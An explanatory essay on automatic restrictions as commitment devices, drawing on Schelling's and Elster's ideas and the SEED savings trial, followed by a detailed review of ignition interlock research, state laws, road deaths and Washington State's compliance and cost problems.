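# Automatic restrictions as commitment devices: from ignition interlocks to treaties and AI systems

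## What an automatic restriction is and how it binds

An automatic restriction is a limit or penalty that takes effect without a new human decision once a mechanism detects a set condition. A simple example is the ignition interlock, a breath-test device that courts or licensing offices order for convicted drunk drivers. The driver blows into a tube, a sensor estimates the alcohol in the breath, and the car will not start if the estimate is above a set level. Nobody has to decide at that moment whether to stop the driver, because the court or licensing office made that decision months earlier when it ordered the device.

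Automatic restrictions are also used outside driving. Some nuclear weapons will not arm without a code, some budget laws cut spending when a legislature misses its target, and UN sanctions can return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. Engineers have proposed or built similar limits for AI chips and for AI agents, meaning AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. Many of these mechanisms are also commitment devices, which are arrangements that someone makes now to remove a later option or make it less attractive, so that a promise is kept.

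### Parts, kinds and errors

The breath-test car has seven parts, which people attack and argue about separately. The rule is that the driver must not drive after drinking more than a set amount. The sensor measures a proxy for the rule, here the alcohol in one breath. The decision logic compares the reading with a threshold, and the condition it tests for is the trigger. When that condition is met, the restriction keeps the engine off. An override is a permitted way to set the restriction aside in a particular case, such as a one-time code that lets a mechanic move the car. The record is the log of tests that an official can read afterwards. The key holder is whoever can lift, change or remove the restriction, in this case the authority that ordered the device and the company that services it, but not the driver.

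An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. An automatic penalty leaves the action possible but imposes a sanction once the mechanism detects it, as when a camera on a toll road reads a number plate and the operator's computer sends the owner a fine. A voluntary lock is a block or penalty requested by the person it restricts.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) define a commitment device as something that makes certain future choices more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". This covers both penalties and blocks, since on this view a block is an infinitely large penalty. In practice the two differ because a block has to work before the act, using whatever the sensor can measure in time, while a penalty can be imposed later, when there is better evidence.

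Sensors make two kinds of error. The gate at a clothes shop's door may sound for a customer who has paid if the cashier forgot to remove the tag. This is a false trigger, an activation against someone who was not breaking the rule. The same gate does not sound for a thief who pulled the tag off in the fitting room, which is a missed violation. A stricter threshold usually reduces missed violations but increases false triggers, and only a better sensor reduces both.

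Designers must also decide what happens to a restriction when a fault occurs. The electric lock on a fire exit should fail open, meaning that it releases when the power goes out, while the lock on a bank vault should fail closed, meaning that it stays locked. A lock that fails open gives anyone who wants to get past it a reason to break it, but one that fails closed will eventually trap someone who did nothing wrong.

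### Why people bind themselves

People sometimes ask for restrictions on themselves, and their reasons are less obvious than a court's reasons for restricting a drunk driver. The economist Thomas Schelling, known for his work on bargaining and arms control, spent years on this puzzle. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling 1982) gives the example of a hotel guest who expects to want to watch the late film. Such a guest would normally make sure the room has a television, but he may instead ask for a room without one so that he can't act on that wish. Schelling would even have paid extra to have the set disconnected.

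He described this as behaving as if two selves took turns in command, with no referee above them. Because the two are never present together, they can hardly bargain, so the self in charge now has to act strategically against the later one, for example by keeping no liquor or car keys in the house. In another article, *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, he lists handing the keys to somebody else and throwing them into the darkness. A friend can return the keys in an emergency, but throwing them into the darkness leaves no such override.

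The old model for automatic restrictions is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship towards them. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, opens with Homer's lines, in which the crew must tie him tighter if he begs to be released. The crew matters as much as the rope, because the sailors could release him, and the wax in their ears keeps them from hearing the song that might tempt them to do it.

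The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) after the story. He defines binding oneself as making a decision now that raises the chance of carrying out another decision later, by setting up some causal process in the outside world. A private resolution therefore does not bind a person in the way that Ulysses's rope does. Elster also proposed, as Schelling reports, that the two selves differ in kind, since one plans ahead and arranges constraints while the other attends only to the episode at hand. He took this as a reason to treat the planner as the authentic self. Schelling was less sure, because he thought both selves could be authentic, in which case a bystander who restrains one of them is taking sides.

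Ropes and machines matter here partly because the law does little to help people bind themselves. A legal promise needs an addressee, who can release the person who made it, so someone who makes a promise to himself can release himself whenever he likes. Schelling noted that an American could not check into a weight-loss camp and legally bind its managers to keep him once he asked to leave. Nor does anyone else have an interest in making a man do the push-ups he swore to do before breakfast, as a lender has in collecting a debt. An automatic device can enforce such a promise without anyone having a stake in the outcome, as long as its sensor works. Schelling considered several automatic restrictions, such as a bank that would not honour his cheque unless he passed a diagnostic test, or licence plates that did not permit him to drive at night.

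Promises to other people work differently. Schelling saw a paradox in them, that full freedom includes the freedom to give some of it up, because by doing so "I gain influence over the choices of others". His earlier book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay above a certain price. A seller who believes in the bet can only accept that price or lose the sale. The bet is an automatic penalty, but it helps the buyer only if the seller believes in it, so a secret bet, or one that the buyer can call off, gains him nothing. A commitment device meant to influence other people therefore depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another party's restriction is real, working and complete. The hotel guest doesn't need this, because he can see for himself whether there is a television.

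Schelling still did not think people should be able to impose any restriction they want on themselves. A man who pledged a forfeit for smoking may learn that he is dying and no longer have a reason to abstain. Someone who gave up her licence may need to drive in an emergency. The central difficulty in designing any override is letting these people out without undoing the commitment for everybody else. Schelling worried most about coercion. A Los Angeles judge had offered probation to a welfare mother convicted of fraud on condition that she agree to be sterilized. Once people can give binding assurances, employers and parole boards can demand them, so a restriction that looks voluntary on paper may be coerced.

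### A savings account with the key at the bank

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested whether people want such locks and whether the locks change what they do. Working with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, they designed an account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits). Each client chose either a date or a target sum when opening the account and could not change the choice later. The client could withdraw nothing until the date came or the balance reached the sum. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, so clients got nothing in return for the restriction.

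To use the override, a client had to provide a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member, or an official's document showing a move out of the bank's area. Nobody used it in the first six months. Most clients also paid a small fee for a locked box for collecting small change at home, and the bank kept the only key. The box was easy to break, so that barrier was mostly psychological.

The researchers randomly assigned half of 4,001 clients to the offer, a quarter to a marketing group and a quarter to a control group. Clients in the marketing group got the same home visit and talk about savings goals but no offer of the new account, which helps to separate the effect of the lock from that of the talk. The results cover the 1,777 clients who completed a survey beforehand. The survey included a choice between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then a choice between 200 pesos in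 six months and 300 in seven. Some people take the 200 pesos now but say they would wait for the 300 in the later case, an inconsistency like that of Schelling's hotel guest.

The bank's marketers offered SEED to 710 clients, and 202 of them (28 percent) opened an account. Women whose survey answers reversed in this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one, though this estimate was only borderline statistically significant. The difference for men was small and could easily have been due to chance.

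After twelve months, clients in the offer group, including those who turned the account down, had added an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more to their bank balances than the control group. That is roughly 81 percent of the average starting balance. However, the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the 288-peso gap with the marketing group is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because a few large savers can sway these averages, the researchers also looked at how many clients raised their balances by more than a fifth. Clients in the offer group were about 10 percentage points more likely to do so than the control group and 6 points more likely than the marketing group, and both results are solid. The lock probably increased saving beyond what the visit alone achieved.

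Use of the account was very uneven. After a year, half of the SEED accounts held only the 100-peso opening deposit, because the lock prevented withdrawals but didn't require further deposits. But clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date.

*Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) found from the bank's records that after two and a half years the 81 percent gain had shrunk to 33 percent and was no longer significant. Even the heavy users had stopped using the account after the first year, and the researchers suspected that a bank would have to keep prompting people to set new goals. Married women who got the offer also gained more say in household decisions, and their households bought more of the durable goods that women typically use. Self-control alone would not explain these changes. One plausible reading is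 that the lock also protected the savings from relatives, because a woman who cannot withdraw her money has a reason to refuse a husband who asks for it.

### Few people ask for a lock

Seven in ten of the clients who heard the offer declined it, which is typical. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observed that usually only a minority of experimental subjects choose to restrict their own future choices, and that they rarely agree to pay much to do so. He also observed that very few commitment products have reached the market without the involvement of behavioural economists.

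Laibson's explanation is a small model of a person with one task to do, such as joining a pension plan. Each day of delay costs a fixed sum, and the effort the task takes varies unpredictably from day to day. The person is present-biased, giving costs on any later day only 70 percent of the weight of costs today, so she keeps being tempted to put the task off. A binding deadline prevents this procrastination, but it may force her to do the task on a day when it takes unusually great effort. Laibson set the average effort at $20, with a standard deviation of about $11.55, and the loss from delay at $5 a day. With those numbers, the person prefers to procrastinate without a deadline, even if setting one up is free. If the deadline costs $5, demand nearly disappears across the ordinary range of values, and it shrinks further if the person is too optimistic about her future self-control. The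 same model suggests that some people may still choose restrictions that are free or nearly free.

Choosing a voluntary restriction is weak evidence that a person needs it or will gain from it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts with self-imposed penalties for missing gym targets, and many signed up to exercise more. The working-paper version reports that about half of them also took a contract to exercise *less*, and it is hard to see what self-control problem would call for both. When the researchers made people more aware of their own time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. In *When Commitment Fails*, a study of commitment savings, people who only partly understood their self-control problem seem to have chosen weak commitments and then defaulted, while those who understood it fully were more cautious about committing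 and better at choosing a contract they could keep.

People live under many restrictions that they never sought. In the lecture *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson argued that private institutions such as firms and schools use many unadvertised forcing mechanisms that help people with self-control. Workers and students accept these limits by joining.

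### Design that works like law

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that technical design can regulate people as law does, whether or not they agreed to it. He identified four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he meant how a place or program is built. A password screen keeps strangers out of a database much as a trespass statute keeps them off a field, but without the need for police. The state enforces a statute by threatening later punishment, so people can still break the rule. Architecture takes effect at the moment of the act and constrains even people who have never heard of the rule. It also lets a designer decide in private what a legislature would have to debate in public, which was a large part of Lessig's worry. Other critics object to making offences impossible, even when the rule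 is sound.

Three questions are worth putting to any automatic restriction, whether it sits in a car, a statute or a chip.

1. Whom does it bind? A court's breath-test device binds a driver who would rather not have it. SEED bound a saver who had asked, and perhaps her husband, who had not. A parliament that passes a budget law is trying to bind itself.
2. Who holds the key? Ulysses could not reach the knots, and the bank's clients could not open the account. Where the party under the restriction can also repeal it, the restriction is only as strong as that party's reluctance to do so.
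3. What can the sensor measure? SEED's designers wanted clients to save up to a target, but the bank could observe only the balance. A client could have borrowed the missing pesos from a friend for five minutes, deposited them and walked out with everything. Ashraf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone did.

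## Ignition interlocks: how they work and how much drunk driving they prevent

Ignition interlocks are a good place to start with these questions because researchers have studied them for decades and have assigned them to drivers at random. The answers are also fairly simple, since the driver does not control the lock and the sensor measures something close to what the law forbids.

*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) describes an early prototype called Quick Key, which tested the driver's reaction time. People's reactions vary so much that it produced many false triggers, and later designs measured alcohol instead. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) reports that the US Department of Transportation saw the first car with a breath-test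 interlock in 1970. Widespread use did not begin until the 1990s. Engineers needed years to make tampering difficult or at least detectable, because an interlock, unlike a police breath tester, is kept in the car of someone who may want to defeat it. By 2014, US offenders had more than 300,000 interlocks in their cars.

### From a breath to a running engine

The driver blows into a mouthpiece, and the breath passes over a fuel cell, a small sensor in which alcohol reacts at an electrode and produces an electric current. More alcohol produces more current, so the device can use the current to estimate the driver's blood alcohol concentration, which US law states in grams per decilitre of blood. Police hand-held testers use the same kind of sensor.

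A small computer then compares the estimate with a preset limit. Most states, including Maryland, set it at 0.025, the level that the federal road-safety agency recommends (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010, *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers*). Florida's programme allowed about twice that, and New Zealand sets the limit at zero. The legal limit for ordinary drivers in most of the United States is 0.08, so interlocks hold offenders to a much stricter limit.

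A control unit in the engine compartment lets the engine start only after the driver gives a breath sample below the alcohol limit, so refusing to blow also keeps the engine off.

A driver can get past the starting test by having a sober friend blow into the device, or can pass it and then drink on the road. The interlock therefore requires more breath samples while the car is moving, generally every 10 to 15 minutes, according to *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an entry in Blueprints' register of crime-prevention programmes. The driver has several minutes to pull over somewhere safe and give the sample.

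A failed retest does not normally cut the engine. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* (2017) describes interlocks as able to stop a car from continuing to operate, but the usual design acts only on the starter. Designers accept that a driver who fails a retest can keep going, because cutting the engine could cause a crash. On a motorway, the car would lose power assistance for its steering and brakes, and the driver behind might not react in time. The device records the failure, and many models sound an alarm until the driver stops. The driver then needs to give a clean breath sample to restart the car. If the driver keeps going, enforcement depends on someone reading the record later.

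The interlock's data log stores the date and time of each failed or refused test, the readings, and any engine start without a test. Drivers typically bring the car in every 30 days, and a technician checks the equipment, recalibrates the sensor (whose readings can drift) and downloads the data. In Maryland, the service company sends the state a report that also covers the number of starts and the distance travelled. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, a month with a violation adds a month to the driver's time in Maryland's programme, and four such months can bring back the original licence suspension. The state also expects at least 50 starts in each reporting period. Drivers with fewer must explain in writing how they have been travelling, since they may be using another car.

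Offenders get around interlocks mainly by driving another car. In a New Mexico sample that Voas cites, police rearrested 1.9 percent of offenders with interlocks for driving drunk in a car without one. Those cases made up 76 percent of all rearrests in the sample. Tampering with the device or having someone else blow into it is a smaller problem, because the retests, the log and, on newer models, a camera usually expose it.

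### The randomised trial in Maryland

Drivers who accept an interlock may differ from those who refuse one, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. The best evidence comes from *Effects of ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers with multiple alcohol offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999), a trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,387 Maryland drivers to an interlock programme or to the state's usual conditions. All had several alcohol offences, had lost their licences and had persuaded a medical board to let them drive again.

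For one year, drivers in the interlock group could legally drive only a car with an interlock. Drivers in the control group had to promise not to drive after drinking any alcohol, and most had to report regularly to a probation monitor who checked on their treatment and sobriety. The trial therefore compared the interlock programme with ordinary supervision, which is a harder test than comparing it with no supervision.

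During that year, police recorded a new alcohol-related traffic violation for 17 of the 698 drivers in the interlock group (2.4 percent) and 46 of the 689 controls (6.7 percent). The relative risk, which is the ratio of these rates, was 0.36, so the interlock group's risk was 64 percent lower. *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* (Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy, 2004), a review for the medical-evidence network Cochrane, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.63 for the relative risk, which is consistent with a true reduction of 37 to 79 percent.

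This is a large relative effect on a fairly rare event. At the rates in this trial, Maryland had to assign about 24 drivers to the programme to prevent one recorded violation in the year. The programme probably prevented many more drunk trips than that, since police catch only a small share of drunk drivers. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice estimates that one fewer person will reoffend for every three to eight interlocks, but it assumes that half of all drivers would reoffend without one.

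Many drivers in the interlock group never had an interlock. Blueprints reports that about 64 percent installed one, including 57 percent who did so as ordered and 7 percent who first signed a waiver stating that they owned no vehicle and would not drive one without an interlock. Another 23 percent signed the waiver and did not install one later. The remaining 14 percent did not comply, and their licences stayed suspended.

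Beck and colleagues counted all of these drivers in the interlock group, a method called intention-to-treat analysis. This keeps the comparison fair, because people who obey an order to install a device are probably more careful than people who ignore it. The relative risk of 0.36 therefore applies to all the drivers the state put into the programme, whether or not they installed a device.

In figures that Rauch and colleagues later gave for the same trial, drivers who installed an interlock had 0.38 times the control group's risk. That is almost the same as for the interlock group as a whole, so there is little sign that the third of the group who did without a device diluted the result. Drivers who failed to comply had 0.76 times the control group's risk. These figures imply that only one or two of the 17 reoffenders were drivers with waivers, who spent most or all of the year without a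 device. Many of the drivers with waivers may have had no car, or the restriction on their licence may have been enough to deter them. The trial is good evidence for the programme, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the device.

### What the other studies add

The Cochrane review also found ten controlled trials without random assignment. Their results generally pointed in the same direction, for both first and repeat offenders, but most of the trials were of low quality. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, which presents the findings of a US public health task force, added four later studies, for a total of 15. In the 13 studies that covered the period when the interlock was installed, re-arrests fell by a median of 67 percent. In the 11 that followed drivers after removal, re-arrest rates returned to about the level of offenders who had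 never had an interlock.

The 67 percent figure is close to the Maryland trial's result, which gives it some support, but most of the studies behind it compared drivers who had interlocks with drivers under suspension. The interlock drivers tended to be older and richer, to drive more, and to have more offences or more serious ones. Some of these differences would overstate the device's effect and others would understate it, and they may not cancel out. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of other reviews, judged the task force's work to be at high risk of bias for reasons like these. It acknowledged the large and consistent effect but rated the evidence only "possibly beneficial".

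Evidence on crashes was thinner. In one study, drivers with interlocks had fewer alcohol-related crashes than drivers with suspended licences. In two studies, drivers with interlocks had substantially more crashes of all kinds, probably because they drove more, although their crash rate was similar to that of the general public. Interlocks are partly a way to let offenders drive again, so their effect on safety depends on what those offenders would otherwise do. Interlocks add driving by offenders who would have obeyed a suspension. But many suspended drivers keep driving illegally, and for them an interlock replaces unsupervised trips with trips that require a breath test.

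### Why the effect fades after removal

The benefit in the first Maryland trial disappeared after the first year. In the second year, the interlock group's rate of new violations was about a third higher than the control group's, though this difference could easily have been due to chance. Over the two years together, the interlock group still did better, with 5.9 percent having a violation, compared with 9.1 percent of the control group.

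The simplest explanation is that an interlock stops offenders from driving drunk without reducing how much they drink. Voas describes a Canadian study that took blood, hair and urine from 300 offenders when they entered an interlock programme and again when they left. Chemical traces of alcohol in such samples can show how much someone has been drinking over days or months. The offenders' total consumption had not changed. Other studies found that drivers fail fewer start-up tests over the months but start their cars about as often. Apparently they learn to keep drinking and driving apart, for example by drinking at home on evenings when they don't need the car. After the interlock is removed, an offender who still drinks as much no longer has to plan this way to be able to start his car.

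Rauch and colleagues offer a more hopeful account based on learning. Getting home safely in effect rewards a drunk driver, and after many such trips he comes to regard the practice as safe. With an interlock, the car won't start after he drinks. If this happens often enough, he may unlearn the habit. On this view, the devices in earlier studies were removed too soon.

Their own trial, the second in Maryland, doubled the restriction period to two years. The state randomly assigned 944 drivers to the interlock programme and 983 to the usual supervision, and the researchers followed both groups for two more years after the restrictions ended. They compared the groups' hazards, meaning the risk at any given moment that a driver who has not yet reoffended will do so. The interlock group's hazard was 36 percent lower during the programme and 26 percent lower in the two years afterwards. It was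 the first study to find a significant benefit after the interlocks were removed.

That later benefit is much less certain than the first. The hazard in the control group was 1.35 times that in the interlock group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.79, so the true difference may be close to zero. The way Maryland ran the programme by then also casts doubt on the learning explanation. The staff had changed, and almost nobody was enforcing the rules. Drivers disconnected the device, refused retests or repeatedly blew above the legal limit without penalty, and the state sent them letters of congratulation at the end. Rauch and colleagues think this laxity is the main reason the effect during the programme was so much smaller than the 64 percent in the first trial. It would be odd for a weaker programme to teach a more lasting lesson, though two years of failed starts might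 have done so even without enforcement.

Treatment may also help the effect last. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice cites an evaluation of an interlock programme in Nova Scotia that included compulsory alcohol counselling. The 929 drivers with interlocks reoffended less than the 326 without, both while the devices were installed and after they were removed. But everyone in the comparison group had turned down a voluntary interlock, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The study also could not separate the effect of the counselling from that of the device.

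Florida used interlock lockouts to decide which drivers needed treatment. Two lockouts within four hours counted as one violation, and three violations led to compulsory treatment. Reoffending was 32 percent lower among drivers who received treatment than among those who did not. Lockouts are a good basis for this decision because they are a strong warning sign. Voas reports that among 19,959 first offenders in Florida, the risk of reoffending after the device was removed rose with the number of lockouts during their six months on it.

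Some states have gone further and made removal depend on behaviour. They extend the interlock period after a fixed number of lockouts, or require the last few months to be free of them. This gives drivers a little control over when the restriction ends, since they have to earn removal and can't just wait for it. The idea is sensible but has little evidence behind it so far, and Voas wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet shown the practice to work. In Florida, first offenders who finished on time later reoffended at about 2 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent for those whose period the state had extended. This doesn't mean that the extension did harm, because the state extended the period only for drivers who had already shown themselves to be a higher risk. A fair test would extend the period at random for some of the drivers who fail.

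### State laws and road deaths

Studies of individual offenders can't show whether interlocks save many lives, because most people who drive drunk on a given night are not in an interlock programme. So researchers have compared fatal crashes across states as the laws changed. Laws that cover all offenders require an interlock even after a first conviction, while weaker laws cover only repeat offenders or those with a very high alcohol reading.

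Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) compared deaths from 1999 to 2013 in the 18 states that adopted all-offender laws between 2004 and 2013 with deaths in the other 32. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in deaths in states that adopted the laws with the change in states that did not. This removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of national trends. CrimeSolutions gives the adjusted rates as 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths per 100,000 people a year with the law and 5.5 without it, a difference of 15 percent. The confidence interval for the difference is 0.1 to 1.5 deaths per 100,000, or about 2 to 27 percent. The reduction appeared only about three years after a law took effect.

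In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, compared impaired drivers in fatal crashes with drivers in fatal crashes that involved no impairment. Its statistician Eric Teoh described this method in PropertyCasualty360's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives, study finds* (2018). It should avoid crediting interlock laws with declines in both groups caused by, for example, safer cars or emptier roads. Laws requiring interlocks for all DUI offenders were associated with 16 percent fewer drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or higher in fatal crashes, compared with having no interlock law. IIHS's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* estimated that adopting these laws in the remaining states could save more than 500 additional lives a year. In 2016, 10,497 people died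 in crashes involving a driver at or above 0.08 percent.

Teoh, Fell and colleagues later published a fuller analysis, *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (2021), using data from 2001 to 2019, when the number of states with all-offender laws rose from 3 to 29. They counted drivers in fatal crashes for each state in each quarter and adjusted for the season, unemployment and lasting differences between states. They excluded California because its law varied by county. Compared with having no law, laws covering repeat offenders were associated with 9 percent fewer impaired drivers in fatal crashes. The figure was 20 percent for laws that also covered offenders with high alcohol readings and 26 percent for laws that covered all offenders.

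The estimated effect rises steadily from the narrowest law to the broadest, as one would expect if the laws work. But the main estimate went from 16 to 26 percent between two analyses with the same lead author and basic comparison, so it probably depends a good deal on the years studied and the statistical model. Teoh and colleagues also cite a study by McGinty and colleagues, covering 1982 to 2013, that found a fall of only 7 percent in fatal crashes with an impaired driver. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, still takes its figures on deaths from Kaufman and Wiebe and from Teoh and colleagues.

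A rough calculation suggests that blocked starts alone could not produce a 26 percent fall. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35 to 40 percent of the drinking drivers who die in crashes have an earlier drunk-driving offence. If every past offender had an interlock that cut their drunk driving by two thirds, the number of impaired drivers in fatal crashes would fall by about a quarter. But only about one offender in five installs the device, which would reduce the fall to about 5 percent.

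Teoh and colleagues suggest that deterrence accounts for the difference. A driver who has never been convicted may take a taxi because he knows that a first offence could mean a year of using an interlock and paying for it. Evidence from Nova Scotia gives this some support. Alcohol-related charges, convictions and crashes fell across the population after the programme began, not only among participants. Alternatively, states that pass strict interlock laws may also police drunk driving harder at about the same time. Teoh and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no consistent way to measure enforcement. The laws probably save lives, but a figure nearer to the lower estimates seems safer than 26 percent, and it would be a mistake to credit the whole effect to locked ignitions.

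### Counting blocked starts

Supporters of interlocks often cite a more direct number. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a US group that lobbies for all-offender laws, claims in *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) that the devices have stopped more than 5.7 million attempts to drive drunk. MADD uses the figure to campaign for stricter laws, which doesn't make it wrong. The devices' logs do record failed tests, but a failed test doesn't always mean that the person would have driven drunk.

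The limit matters most, because a device set at 0.025 blocks a driver at 0.04, which is within the legal limit for other drivers in most states. One person who blows three times in ten minutes may also add three to the total, depending on how attempts are counted. Some drivers probably blow to find out whether they are fit to drive, and would have called a taxi if they had been less sure. Others trigger the device without having drunk anything.

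Blocking a start rarely prevents a crash, even when the driver is well over 0.08, because most drunk trips end without one. It may not prevent the trip either, if the driver has another car. New Zealand's Ministry of Justice reports that courts gave 228 offenders an interlock sentence in one year and that only about half of them received the licence to drive with one. Their devices blocked 989 attempts, or roughly nine for each licensed driver. In the Maryland control group, where nothing stopped drivers from starting their cars, police recorded a new violation by only one driver in 15 over a year. Most of the 989 blocked attempts would therefore probably never have led to an arrest, let alone a death.

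## Ignition interlocks: drivers who never install one and sober drivers locked out

In the first Maryland trial, about a third of the drivers assigned to the interlock programme went without a device. The share is larger in Washington State, even though drivers there cannot wait out the requirement. Anyone convicted of driving under the influence (DUI) must put an interlock in every car they drive or give up driving for good. *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026), an audit by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC), covers 65,782 drivers convicted between January 2018 and June 2025. By June 2025, 27 percent of them had completed the required period with a device and another 14 percent had one in the car. The remaining 59 percent, nearly 39,000 people, had not installed one.

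Other recent estimates for Washington are lower, between 24 and 33 percent. Washington State Patrol's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance Report* (2025) gives 23.6 percent, which matches a snapshot of about 21,000 drivers with a device and 68,000 without. Such a snapshot excludes drivers who have completed the requirement but keeps counting those who never install a device indefinitely. The auditors' 41 percent includes those who have finished, so it better indicates how many drivers eventually comply.

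### Income and the cost of a device

To find out who installs a device, the auditors matched driving and wage records for about 8,000 people convicted between August 2023 and November 2024. Half of them earned less than $28,000 a year, compared with a statewide median wage of $56,000, and more than a quarter earned less than $10,000. The installation rate rose from 30 percent in the lowest income band to 74 percent in the highest.

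An interlock costs about $2,700 for a one-year order, almost a tenth of a year's pay for a driver earning $28,000. The lease is $1,800 of this, and the rest covers installation, calibration, state fees and removal. Court fines and high-risk insurance can bring the total to $5,000.

The auditors also used logistic regression to estimate the chance that a driver would install an interlock, which was 44 percent for a driver earning $25,000, 57 percent at $50,000 and 78 percent at $100,000. The model's coefficients imply that each extra $10,000 of income multiplies the odds of installing by about 1.2. Repeat offenders, whose orders last five or ten years, had odds about a fifth lower than first offenders with one-year orders. Distance hardly mattered, as 40 percent of rural drivers and 41 percent of urban drivers installed the device, although rural drivers lived an average of 38 minutes from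 a service centre and urban drivers 10.

Judges, police and defence lawyers told the auditors that cost keeps people from installing interlocks, and the income figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. Poorer drivers are also less likely to have a car to put a device in. And the auditors measured income over one quarter before the conviction and three quarters after it, so installing a device may itself account for some of the higher income, because a driver who installs one can legally drive to work and is more likely to keep the job. Cheaper devices would probably raise the installation rate, but by less than the gap in installation rates between rich and poor drivers suggests.

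Washington already has a scheme to help with the cost. Drivers qualify if they receive certain state benefits, have a court-appointed lawyer, or have a household income below 125 percent of the federal poverty level ($19,563 for a person living alone in 2025). The scheme covers up to $1,372, about half of a year's costs. Some service centres take this off the bill, while others make the driver pay in full and wait for a refund.

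About 1,900 drivers receive help in an average month, or 11 percent of those with a device. Many more seem to qualify, since 39 percent of the drivers in the matched records earned less than 125 percent of the poverty level for a single person. The Department of Licensing approved about 63 percent of the 4,632 people who applied in the 2025 fiscal year. It refused applicants more often for missing documents than for having too much money. JLARC found that the department had set no goals for the scheme, told few courts or drivers about it and sometimes gave applicants contradictory information.

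With better administration, the assistance program would still soon run short of money. Drivers who have a device but get no assistance pay $21 a month into a fund for those who do. They paid $27.2 million between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years. The state used $14.5 million from the fund for assistance, and the legislature appropriated $15.7 million for administration, studies and other highway safety work. Even if all the money had gone to poor drivers, the fund could not have covered everyone who seems to qualify. A driver on full assistance costs the fund up to $1,120 a year, not counting the waived monthly fee, and a paying driver contributes $252. At those rates, supporting one driver takes between four and five paying drivers, so the fund could assist about 18 percent of drivers with a device.

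California instead makes manufacturers bear the cost. Under the rules described in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Ignition interlock devices* (2026), a driver at or below the poverty level pays 10 percent of the standard price. The driver's share rises with income, and the manufacturer covers the rest. This avoids the fund's limit, though manufacturers may recover the money by charging other customers more.

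### What drivers without a device are doing

Nobody knows how many of Washington's 39,000 drivers without a device still drive, because no agency tracks who has stopped. Some have no car, some have given up driving, some can't get a licence because of other violations, and others drive illegally. Police usually catch a driver without a device only after stopping the car for something else. Even then the officer may not know about the order, because the Department of Licensing does not enforce the contract requirement that manufacturers report installations and removals within 48 hours.

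In 2025, Washington State Patrol troopers set out to reach 2,039 drivers in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, who had been ordered to install an interlock but had no device. They excluded 331 for safety reasons and went to 584 homes. They spoke to 234 people and left notices on 302 doors, and 48 people called back. According to State Patrol, 89 percent of "those contacted" said they knew about the order and were choosing not to drive, for financial, medical or lifestyle reasons.

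This figure is easy to misread because troopers spoke to at most 282 people, counting the callers, or about 14 percent of the 2,039 drivers they were looking for. The Spokesman-Review's *Despite state law, most people ordered to use ignition interlock device don’t* reported that 89 percent of those who responded were not driving, but it also said that State Patrol had contacted all 2,039. The door notices had a response rate of about 16 percent, with 48 calls from 302 notices. State Patrol's own report confusingly gives their "response rate" as 28.64 percent, which is the number of homes visited divided by 2,039.

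The answers are also weak evidence, because driving without the device is a gross misdemeanour and anyone who still drives has good reason to deny it to a trooper at the door. Some apparently admitted it anyway. Brandon Villanti, the sergeant who manages the programme, told legislators that his team had met "quite a few people who were just taking the risk". In describing its 23.6 percent figure, the State Patrol also treats the 68,000 drivers without a device as still driving, though most people told its troopers that they weren't.

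After the visits, 18 people took steps to install a device. Troopers spent 844 hours on the project, or about 47 hours for each of those people, and JLARC reports that the State Patrol paused its routine compliance work for it. Some of the others may have stopped driving because of the visits, a benefit that would not appear in installation figures.

For most drivers in Washington, then, the order works as an ordinary driving ban, with the usual chance of being caught. Drivers who obey it stay off the road, and no device tests the breath of those who don't. Data on reoffending would help to distinguish the two groups. One of the audit's questions was how many drivers with a device had been convicted again, but the published audit gives no figure for them or for drivers without a device. Its statement that interlocks reduce impaired driving is based on research done elsewhere.

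### How much a wider order achieves when few drivers install

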